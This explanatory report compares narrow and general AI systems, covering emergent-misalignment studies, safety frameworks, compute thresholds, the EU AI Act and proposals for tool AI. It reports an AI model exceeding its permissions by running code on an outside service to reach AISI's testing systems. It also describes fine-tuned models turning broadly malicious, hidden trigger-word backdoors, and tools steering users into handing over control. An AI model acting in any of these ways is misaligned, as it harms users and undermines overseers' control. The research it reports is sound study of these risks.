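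The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving dangerous advice. On a set of eight ordinary questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning here malicious or harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

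They compared the result with several controls:

| Training data | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, given without warning | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class | No |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No |

In the third row, the code was identical, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the intent implied by the training examples, which show an assistant secretly harming its users.

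Researchers have also trained models that misbehave only when a particular word appears in the user's message. A company that tested such a model without knowing the word would find nothing wrong.

### Explanations of emergent misalignment

One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model can already imitate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

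In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in a million web documents of the kind used to train language models. The best matches included many stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the model learned the character long before fine-tuning.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They argue that the bad behaviour spreads mostly to questions that the original model represents in a similar way to the training data. They measured the distance between a question and the data as

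$$d = 1 - \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

where h is the list of numbers that the original model produces internally when it reads the question, and c is the average of such lists for the training prompts. The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions further from the training data drew less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the result for any single question is probably harder to predict.

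In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that distance made no difference when they prompted a model to act evil instead of fine-tuning it. This is their best evidence that emergent misalignment is more than a change of character. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts where misalignment will appear.

Both accounts may be partly right, since a villainous character could show more strongly in answers to questions that resemble the training data. On either account, the narrow training brought out something the general model already contained. A chess engine trained on bad moves would only play bad chess, because it has learned nothing about Nazis that the training could bring out.

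### How much this should worry a company

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records probably won't cause emergent misalignment by accident. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the effect. Incorrect data written by people rather than by another AI caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become somewhat incoherent. Deliberate tampering with the training data is a more realistic danger.

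More training can repair a misaligned model, but the repair may not last. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Rao and colleagues found that success in such experiments can depend on superficial features of the data. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to fix the model, and it resisted a second round of bad training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, but a company should not assume that a repair will last because it worked in someone else's experiment.

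### Ways to make a general model narrower

The surest way to get a narrow model is to train it only on its task, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. This works for many tasks, but some skills may be hard to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial problem about parity (whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd or even number of ones). The hard task was to find the parity of 16 digits, and each of four easy tasks was to find the parity of a different four of those digits.

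Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks and another 40 on the hard task alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the first group learned the hard task and none of the second group did. The broader training probably helped because a network could learn the four small parities first and then combine them. Michaud and colleagues admit that the problem is fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad range of text. A delivery bot is a harder case, because customers can phrase a complaint in endless ways and mention almost anything.

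Another approach is to start with a general model and cut parts out. Michaud and colleagues removed neurons, the network's processing units, from a small language model and then trained what was left on Python code. This produced a good small Python model with less data than training one from scratch. But removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python, so the model apparently has no separate set of Python neurons to keep. The researchers didn't test what else the smaller model could still do, so they didn't show that it was narrower than the original.

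A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a method called distillation. The small model may also pick up traits unrelated to the task. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model can become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

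Unlearning methods are meant to remove one skill and leave the rest intact. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports methods that reduced a chosen skill, such as coding or maths, by more than 80%, while general knowledge and other skills fell by less than 10%. A reduction of that size may not be enough for a dangerous skill. If a model used to solve half of a set of problems, an 80% reduction would leave it solving a tenth. Someone who made ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

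Removed knowledge may also come back if someone with the weights trains the model further, as with Evo 2. Unlearning can also have side effects. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a model unlearn its refusals in a narrow area can lead to emergent misalignment. Refusals are a safeguard, though, so removing a dangerous skill may be less risky.

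Limits on tools and permissions restrict what the model can reach without changing the model itself. A bot with no connection to the payment system cannot issue a refund, whatever a customer persuades it to write. As with AlphaZero, an engineer can check most of these limits without understanding the neural network.

The limits must withstand a model that may look for gaps in them. In one of AISI's tests, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. This is only one case, but in it an outside limit held after the rules had failed. Such limits are less effective against harmful text, since a person can read it and act on it.

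### Judging a system as if its restrictions had failed

A practical way to judge one of these products is to ask what it is connected to and what it could do if its restrictions failed. Instructions, filters and trained refusals should not count as protection in this test. Limits on tools should count only if someone has checked that the model in use cannot get around them.

| System | Abilities if the restrictions failed | Connected to | Plausible harm |
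|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Chess | A screen | Cheating at chess |
| Language model whose interface accepts only legal moves | Everything the model can do | A chessboard | Lost games |
| Delivery bot that only writes text | Everything the model can do | Customers | Bad advice, or help with malware |
| Delivery bot that can issue refunds | Everything the model can do | Customers, payments and personal records | Theft or leaked addresses |
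| Coding assistant with a shell | Everything the model can do | A company's computers | Deleted data or a break-in |

The last four systems could all run on the same model, and they differ only in what they are connected to. The second could be nearly as harmless as Stockfish, even though its model is far more capable.

Evaluators can sometimes test the first part directly. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, as well as the final one. A company that rents another company's model usually can't get such a version, so it would have to rely on the developer's published tests.

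This test measures how bad a failure could be, not how likely it is. One could object that this is too strict, because restrictions work most of the time and ignoring them makes every bot on a powerful model look dangerous. But a popular product gives its restrictions many chances to fail. If a bot has a million conversations a month and its restrictions fail in one of every 10,000, they fail 100 times a month. Those failures cost the shop at most $5,000 if the bot can refund no more than $50 per conversation, but a single failure could cost more than that if the bot can refund any amount.

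As with the dual-use tools discussed earlier, the test also needs to measure how much harm a system adds. Someone who wants help with malware gains little from tricking a delivery bot if the same model is available directly from its developer. The bot adds more danger if its filters are weaker than the developer's, or if nobody monitors its conversations. For most small products, a product's connections therefore matter more than the model's full range of abilities.

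A shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model, because the new version might answer delivery questions exactly as the old one did but be much better at finding a way into the payment system.

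## How do tiered safety schemes classify narrow systems?

Most tiered safety schemes put narrow systems in their lowest tier or leave them out, though the EU's AI Act is an important exception. The result depends on what a scheme sorts by. AI companies sort models by capability, meaning what a model could do or help someone do. Several laws sort by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act also sorts systems by use, so a simple program can face strict rules if it helps decide who gets a job.

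### The chess program in Anthropic's first policy

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that "manifestly and obviously pose no risk of catastrophe". The examples were a language model from 2018 and "an AI system trained only to play chess". Models at this level needed no safeguards to protect their weights or control their use.

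A chess program stays safe however well it plays, whereas language models from 2018 were safe because they were weak. By 2023, their successors had improved enough for Anthropic to put Claude 2 in ASL-2.

Anthropic's (2023) announcement, published the same day, used a slightly different example, a system "that only plays chess". That phrase could also describe a language model whose interface accepts only legal moves, even though the model has many other abilities. The policy's wording is less open to this reading because it refers to how the system was trained.

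The policy also defined catastrophe narrowly, as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which Anthropic called important but outside the policy's scope.

Under this definition, a biased hiring filter belongs in ASL-1 because the harm it does is too small for a higher level. Submarine-detection software might also belong there, because it could contribute to a nuclear war only indirectly, by frightening a rival into launching first. An ASL-1 classification therefore does not establish that a narrow system is harmless.

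The higher levels did not require a model to be general. ASL-3 included any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, for example by making new methods of attack possible. A genome model might meet that definition. Anthropic also counted abilities that somebody could add for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $10 million to train, the limit would be $100,000, enough for many of the cheap kinds of repurposing described earlier. But Anthropic's commitments were mainly about future versions of Claude, so they did not restrict genome models built by others.

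### How ASL-1 disappeared

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October 2024, redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards instead of a type of model. This was partly a clarification, since the levels already referred mainly to safety measures, according to a footnote in the first version.

The new version had no ASL-1 and made the ASL-2 safeguards the default for every Anthropic model. If the company had built a chess program, it would in theory have had to publish a model card and enforce a usage policy for it. Omitting ASL-1 made no practical difference because Anthropic builds large language models.

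Anthropic came to use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needed. For example, a model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because it had found that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels.

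Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. In this version, Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the safeguards it already has. It no longer lists the controls that more capable future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is low.

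A flexible standard suits narrow systems. The developer of a chess engine could make a convincing argument in one page, while the developer of a genome model would have to discuss viruses and laboratories. But someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new arrangements still rely largely on companies' reports about themselves, and warns that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

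Anthropic has also changed what it means by "catastrophic risk". The term now refers to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", without giving a number of deaths or explicitly excluding indirect harm. The policy's specific thresholds still cover only chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research, so they do not cover submarine-detection software, even if the new definition might.

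A genome model is hard to classify under the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons because that threshold concerns AI that could replace scarce human experts. In Anthropic's example, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates uses a model to design and deploy a weapon. Without the model, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

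A genome model might reach this threshold if design were the only skill the team lacked. It would not be enough if the team also needed help testing or spreading the virus. A general-purpose agent that could operate the genome model and help with the other stages would be much more likely to qualify.

Anthropic's policy still allows a safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible. Such arguments are getting harder to make for general models. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. A narrow system like AlphaZero requires no such judgement because it clearly cannot automate AI research.

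### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar standard for harm: death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI dropped the earlier levels "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in its work, so a chess engine has no level in this scheme either.

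OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
2. Researchers can measure the ability.
3. The harm would reach the scale described above.
4. The harm would not be possible with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that people could stop. The invented hospital alarm would be excluded even though it causes 1,000 extra deaths a year, because hospitals could switch it off once they noticed. A company can reasonably focus on emergencies, as long as somebody else is checking hospital software.

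The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and other deployments that could plausibly reach one of the thresholds, which could include a specialised biological model. The closest example is GPT-Rosalind-6, a life-sciences model described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026). OpenAI tested it on tasks such as predicting what a protein does and whether a coronavirus can enter cells, as well as on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its safeguards include limiting access to trusted users. But GPT-Rosalind-6 seems to be a specialised version of a general model, unlike a model trained only on DNA.

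OpenAI also lists arguments that could show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, such as that the model can't carry out tasks by itself or that the system gives it no output channel for doing the damage. Much the same arguments support the case that AlphaZero is safe, but for a language model, whether they hold depends on how the developer connects it to other software.

In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to combine its safeguards across training and release. The pressure to revise these schemes comes from the most capable general models, so narrow systems are unlikely to get much attention.

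Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, similarly sets "critical capability levels" for abilities that could lead to severe harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It also has a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind makes some of the best-known narrow systems in biology, including AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, but its framework has no separate levels for biological design tools.

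### What training compute can and can't show

Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For many language and genome models, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of words, word fragments or DNA letters processed in training. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes a prediction and about four when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights.

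GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion word fragments, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, probably took more than 10²³ operations.

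A Go program and an early general-purpose language model therefore needed broadly similar amounts of compute, even though their abilities had almost nothing in common. For this reason, most rules combine a compute threshold with a condition about what kind of model it is:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Models it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ | Models that generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video |
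| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | General-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Models built for a wide range of tasks |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | Any model |
| The same executive order | 10²³ | Models trained mainly on biological sequences |

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission described the 10²³ criterion as indicative, meaning that the facts about a model can override it. A model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is excluded even if its developer used 10²⁴ operations to train it. A chess program fails the criterion regardless of compute because it generates moves rather than language, images or video.

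Evo 2 used about 20 times the threshold compute, but it doesn't meet the criterion for general-purpose models because it generates DNA. One could still argue, as Bengio and colleagues do, that it is general-purpose because it performs many different tasks within biology. But classifying it that way would do little for safety, because the basic duties for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation and copyright, and open models are exempt from some of them. Duties to assess and reduce severe risks apply only to models with systemic risk. Evo 2 used about a fifth of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk, though the Commission can also designate smaller general-purpose models.

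Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for a new model only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A shop that fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about deliveries will use far less than that.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, excludes narrow systems more firmly. It applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A chess engine would fall outside the law even if its training took ten times the law's compute threshold. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to follow California's law closely, uses the same compute threshold.

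California's threshold for catastrophe is much lower than the companies'. Its definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A narrow system could conceivably cause that much harm, although the law counts only certain causes. Knight Capital's faulty trading program lost almost half a billion dollars in 45 minutes. But the law would not cover such a program, because it isn't a foundation model.

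President Biden's 2023 executive order is the only rule in the table that singled out narrow biological models. It required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a thousandth of that for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials would have known that such a model existed, but the order did not stop anyone from training or releasing it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the Arc Institute released Evo 2 the following month.

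The lower compute threshold for specialised models was sensible in principle, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a size where a general one would not be. But it would have missed small tools such as MegaSyn, the drug-discovery software that proposed toxic molecules. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it does not replace examining them.

### The EU AI Act's tiers of use

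The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the main law that classifies AI systems by what people use them for. Its tiers work roughly like this:

| Tier | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, face databases built by indiscriminate scraping of the internet | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk | Systems used in hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and many medical devices | Strict duties, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy |
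| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, chess engines | Almost no new duties |

These tiers don't depend on how narrow a system is. A statistical formula with twenty weights can be high-risk if it counts as AI and scores loan applicants, while a superhuman chess engine is in the bottom tier. This fits the evidence from ordinary use, where even technically simple systems caused harm because of the decisions they informed.

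The Act would treat several of the systems discussed earlier quite strictly. The Dutch model that scored childcare benefit claims would probably be high-risk, because it helped public officials decide whose benefits to examine. Software that police use to identify people in recorded images is generally high-risk. The Act prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing child. A sepsis predictor is usually high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval.

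The systems with the clearest links to war and financial crises mostly fall outside the strict tiers. The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to target recognisers or nuclear warning systems. Trading programs are not on the high-risk list, although other EU rules govern algorithmic trading. Self-driving cars come mainly under vehicle safety law. A system can therefore fall outside the strict tiers because another law applies, because governments wanted to keep control of the subject, or because the system is low-risk.

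### What counts as a "narrow procedural task"

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk because of the area in which people use them. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it requires at least one of these conditions:

1. The system performs a "narrow procedural task".
2. It improves the result of work that a human has already finished.
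3. It detects unusual patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The EU AI Act's exemption for "narrow procedural tasks" depends on how small a part a system plays in a decision, not on how many things the system can do. A program that only ranks job applicants is a narrow AI system, but ranking people is not a narrow procedural task. The Act's examples of such tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications.

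The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance, health or behaviour. A program that copies dates from CVs into a spreadsheet could be exempt, but not if it uses those dates to predict who will be a good employee.

Even a simple task can affect the outcome of hiring. If an employer gets 10,000 applications and a program wrongly deletes 0.5% of them as duplicates, fifty people lose their chance of a job without anyone having judged them unsuitable. A person who searches only the remaining applications will never find the mistake. The program would need to keep the deleted applications and show them to a person before anyone could call its risk insignificant.

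Systems with several parts are harder to classify. A recruitment product might copy text from CVs, remove duplicates, score the applicants and arrange interviews. If regulators assessed each part separately, only the scoring might count as high-risk, and a company could try to avoid the rules by selling the parts as different products. But the scores depend on the copied text, so a copying mistake could prevent an applicant from getting an interview. It makes more sense to assess together all the parts that contribute to the decision.

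The Commission published draft guidelines on the exemption and on multi-part systems in May 2026. Clear guidance matters because the company that supplies a system decides first whether the exemption applies, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it does. The company must document its reasons, and regulators can challenge them.

### Later deadlines and a ban on nudification

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It moved the main deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A CV-sorting program sold in December 2026 is therefore classified as high-risk, but the main duties for that category don't yet apply to it.

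The regulation also banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Until then, the Act had treated such images mainly as deepfakes, which people must label as artificial, but a label does little for victims when the images are shared.

The ban moved nudification apps from the transparency tier to the prohibited tier, although the technology had not changed. Classifying by use lets lawmakers respond to evidence of harm without having to show that a model is powerful, but they tend to respond late. DeepNude, an early nudification app, appeared in 2019, seven years before the ban.

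### Four systems under each scheme

The table below compares how the schemes would treat four hypothetical systems. The chess engine, the CV classifier and the genome model, which is similar to Evo 2, were each trained only for their own tasks. The nudification app adapts a general image generator. Each company's policy applies only to its own models, so those rows show how the policy would treat the system if that company had built it.

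| Scheme | Chess engine | CV-sorting classifier | Genome design model | Nudification app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | ASL-1 | ASL-1 | ASL-2 or ASL-3, depending on tests | ASL-1 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Below every threshold | Below every threshold | Probably below every threshold by itself | Below every threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No level | No level | No level, High or Critical, depending on tests | No level |
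| EU criterion for general-purpose models | Not met | Not met | Probably not met | Perhaps met by the image generator |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above 10²³ FLOP | Not covered |
| EU AI Act's tiers of use | Minimal risk | High-risk | Minimal risk, or outside the Act if used only for research | Prohibited |

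The schemes all classify the chess engine the same way, but they differ on the CV classifier and the nudification app. Schemes that address catastrophic risk put both in their lowest tier, while a law that addresses harm to individuals puts both in its upper tiers. These results are compatible, but a single scale of danger can't represent them, because a system can ruin someone's life without threatening thousands of people.

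In Anthropic's 2023 scheme, the genome model could not have been in ASL-1, which covered only obviously safe models. A model that has helped researchers write working virus genomes is not obviously safe, even if those viruses infect only bacteria. Whether it belonged in ASL-2 or ASL-3 would have depended on test results.

Of the four systems, only the genome model could plausibly lead to mass death, yet no binding rule in the table would require its developer to test it for dangerous abilities. The CV classifier will face far stricter legal duties.

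Each kind of scheme fails to cover the genome model for a different reason. The AI Act's tiers depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, which for a genome model is research or medicine. That works for nudification apps, whose intended purpose is harmful, but it doesn't account for a terrorist misusing a genome model. The compute thresholds still in force apply to general-purpose models. Capability schemes would fit best, but they are voluntary, and many biological tools come from universities and research institutes that haven't adopted one.

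### Should governments close the gap?

The case for closing the gap starts with how much harm is possible and how hard a mistake would be to undo. A government can order a company to stop using a biased CV classifier, but it can't recall a genome model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lawmakers waited for clear evidence of harm from nudification apps, but waiting would be reckless with genome models if the first clear evidence might be an epidemic.

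The gap could also matter more as general models get better safeguards. If Claude and ChatGPT refuse to help design a virus, an attacker has more reason to look for a specialised model that cannot refuse. Skilled attackers could operate it themselves, and others might have an unmonitored agent with public weights operate it for them.

However, no biological design tool is known to have produced a working weapon, and the same tools could lead to better vaccines and drugs. A rule that delayed a useful treatment by a year could also cause deaths, though nobody would know which patients the treatment would have saved.

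The developers are also very different from the companies that California regulates. A university laboratory with five researchers may have nobody free to write safety reports, whereas a firm with $500 million in revenue can hire people to do it. If the rules were expensive to follow, some laboratories might stop releasing useful tools.

This objection is much stronger against a broad rule than a targeted one. Suppose a safety assessment costs $50,000, an invented figure. Assessing all 1,107 tools in the survey described earlier would cost about $55 million, while assessing only the 13 or so that the researchers judged to have high potential for misuse would cost about $650,000. The researchers examined only 57 tools in detail, so others may also have high potential for misuse, but assessors could probably rule out most tools by asking a few questions about their training data and outputs.

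One country's rule won't stop a determined developer elsewhere, and the surveyed tools came from 76 countries, which is a good reason to seek international agreement. But many developers aren't trying to evade rules, and they depend on public grants, journals and websites that host models. Any of these could require a safety assessment before a release.

Governments could also concentrate on screening DNA orders, which is probably the best single safeguard. But future design tools may make it possible to evade screening, so relying on it alone would be unwise.

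The case for a targeted rule is stronger than the case for leaving things as they are. A reasonable version would use a few simple questions to pick out tools that might help someone design or modify dangerous viruses or toxins, and require independent experts to assess them before release. Most tools would need no further checks, and only approved users could access the riskiest ones.

Such a rule would have to cover modified models as well as new ones. Evo 2, for example, might do well in an assessment because its developers left human viruses out of its training data, but those genomes are so small that someone could train the model on them with a tiny fraction of the original compute. If the rule borrowed the EU's test, which counts a modified model as new only if the modification used about a third of the original compute, nobody would have to assess the modified version.

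## Would building only narrow systems avoid the dangers of general AI?

Building only narrow systems would probably avoid the gravest danger of general AI, which is that people lose control of it. It would not prevent misuse, and it would work only if companies and governments resisted a strong temptation to build more general ones. The best-known versions of the idea rule out only certain kinds of AI, such as AI that carries out its own plans, rather than everything that isn't narrow.

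### Four versions of the proposal

The debate about "tool AI" began with a charity review. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, assessed a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky replied that AI might not need goals at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. In general, such a program calculates

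$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} P(A, D)$$

where A is a possible action, D is the data the program has, and P is a score, such as how quickly a route reaches the destination. A tool shows the best action, A\*, to a person and explains it, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky suggested leaving out the second. A tool of this kind could still be as general as any agent.

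The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", which *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually do almost anything, although no single part could. In a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that it was mainly a forecast of how AI would develop and partly advice.

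Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* locates the danger where three properties meet. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long or complex tasks without much human oversight. Generality is a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody trained for. Intelligence here means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best. Aguirre's rules get stricter as a system combines more of these properties:

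| Tier | Strong in | Needed to train it | Needed to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is low) |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration with the government | A safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Government approval in advance | A guaranteed limit on risk and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
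| RT-4 | Any model above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could claim an exemption from this liability. Today's leading language models would probably be in RT-3, because they can work alone for hours and match experts at many tasks.

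By these criteria AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in RT-1. MuZero, the game-playing program that also learned to compress video, is in RT-2 because Aguirre counts it as general. A model that designed viruses at an expert level and did nothing else would be in RT-1 with AlphaFold. Aguirre says in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive. He is right, but this means the three properties are not enough, because they leave out what a system is good at, as does Google DeepMind's grid of performance and generality.

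The fourth and shortest version, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that supporters ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The organiser's announcement, Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, describes AI tools enthusiastically.

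| Proposal | Would permit | Would forbid or discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | AI of any generality that only presents results to people | AI that carries out its own plans |
| AI services | Services at any level of ability, including ones that improve AI | A single general agent with open-ended goals |
| Aguirre's tiers | Most narrow, weak or passive systems, with more checks on stronger ones | Anything above the compute caps, and general agents that nobody can show to be safe |
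| October 2025 statement | Everything short of superintelligence, including general models | Superintelligence, until both conditions are met |

### Dangerous plans from a system with no goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that Karnofsky's tool only sounds simple. A driver can tell whether a suggested route makes sense. But if a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can check the prediction by reading the sequence, so the human who is supposed to be in charge has to trust the tool.

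Choosing what to tell people is also harder than it looks. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate, so a tool that scored its answers only on those measures would rate this one highly, even with no ill will.

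The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A sufficiently powerful search can find solutions that its designers never imagined, and some may be harmful. Bostrom's example is an experiment in which a computer searched for a circuit that would produce a regular electrical oscillation without one of the usual components. It found a circuit that acted as a radio, picking up oscillations from nearby computers. The search tried many designs and kept the ones that scored well, without any desire to build a radio. *Superintelligence 16*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, sums up the argument as the claim that a strong enough search is "more or less a goal".

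Plans might also favour giving the AI more to do. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself may be the user's most effective resource, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Tools versus agents* adds that plans which bring the user back for more advice will tend to score well. A user who always followed the highest-scoring plan could gradually hand over control, even though the tool never acted.

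Drexler has a good answer to part of this, which is that a designer can score each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, ignoring the effects of somebody reading it. The score would then leave out how bad news affects the patient. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, though Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing. This way of scoring also doesn't address harmful plans that appear sound.

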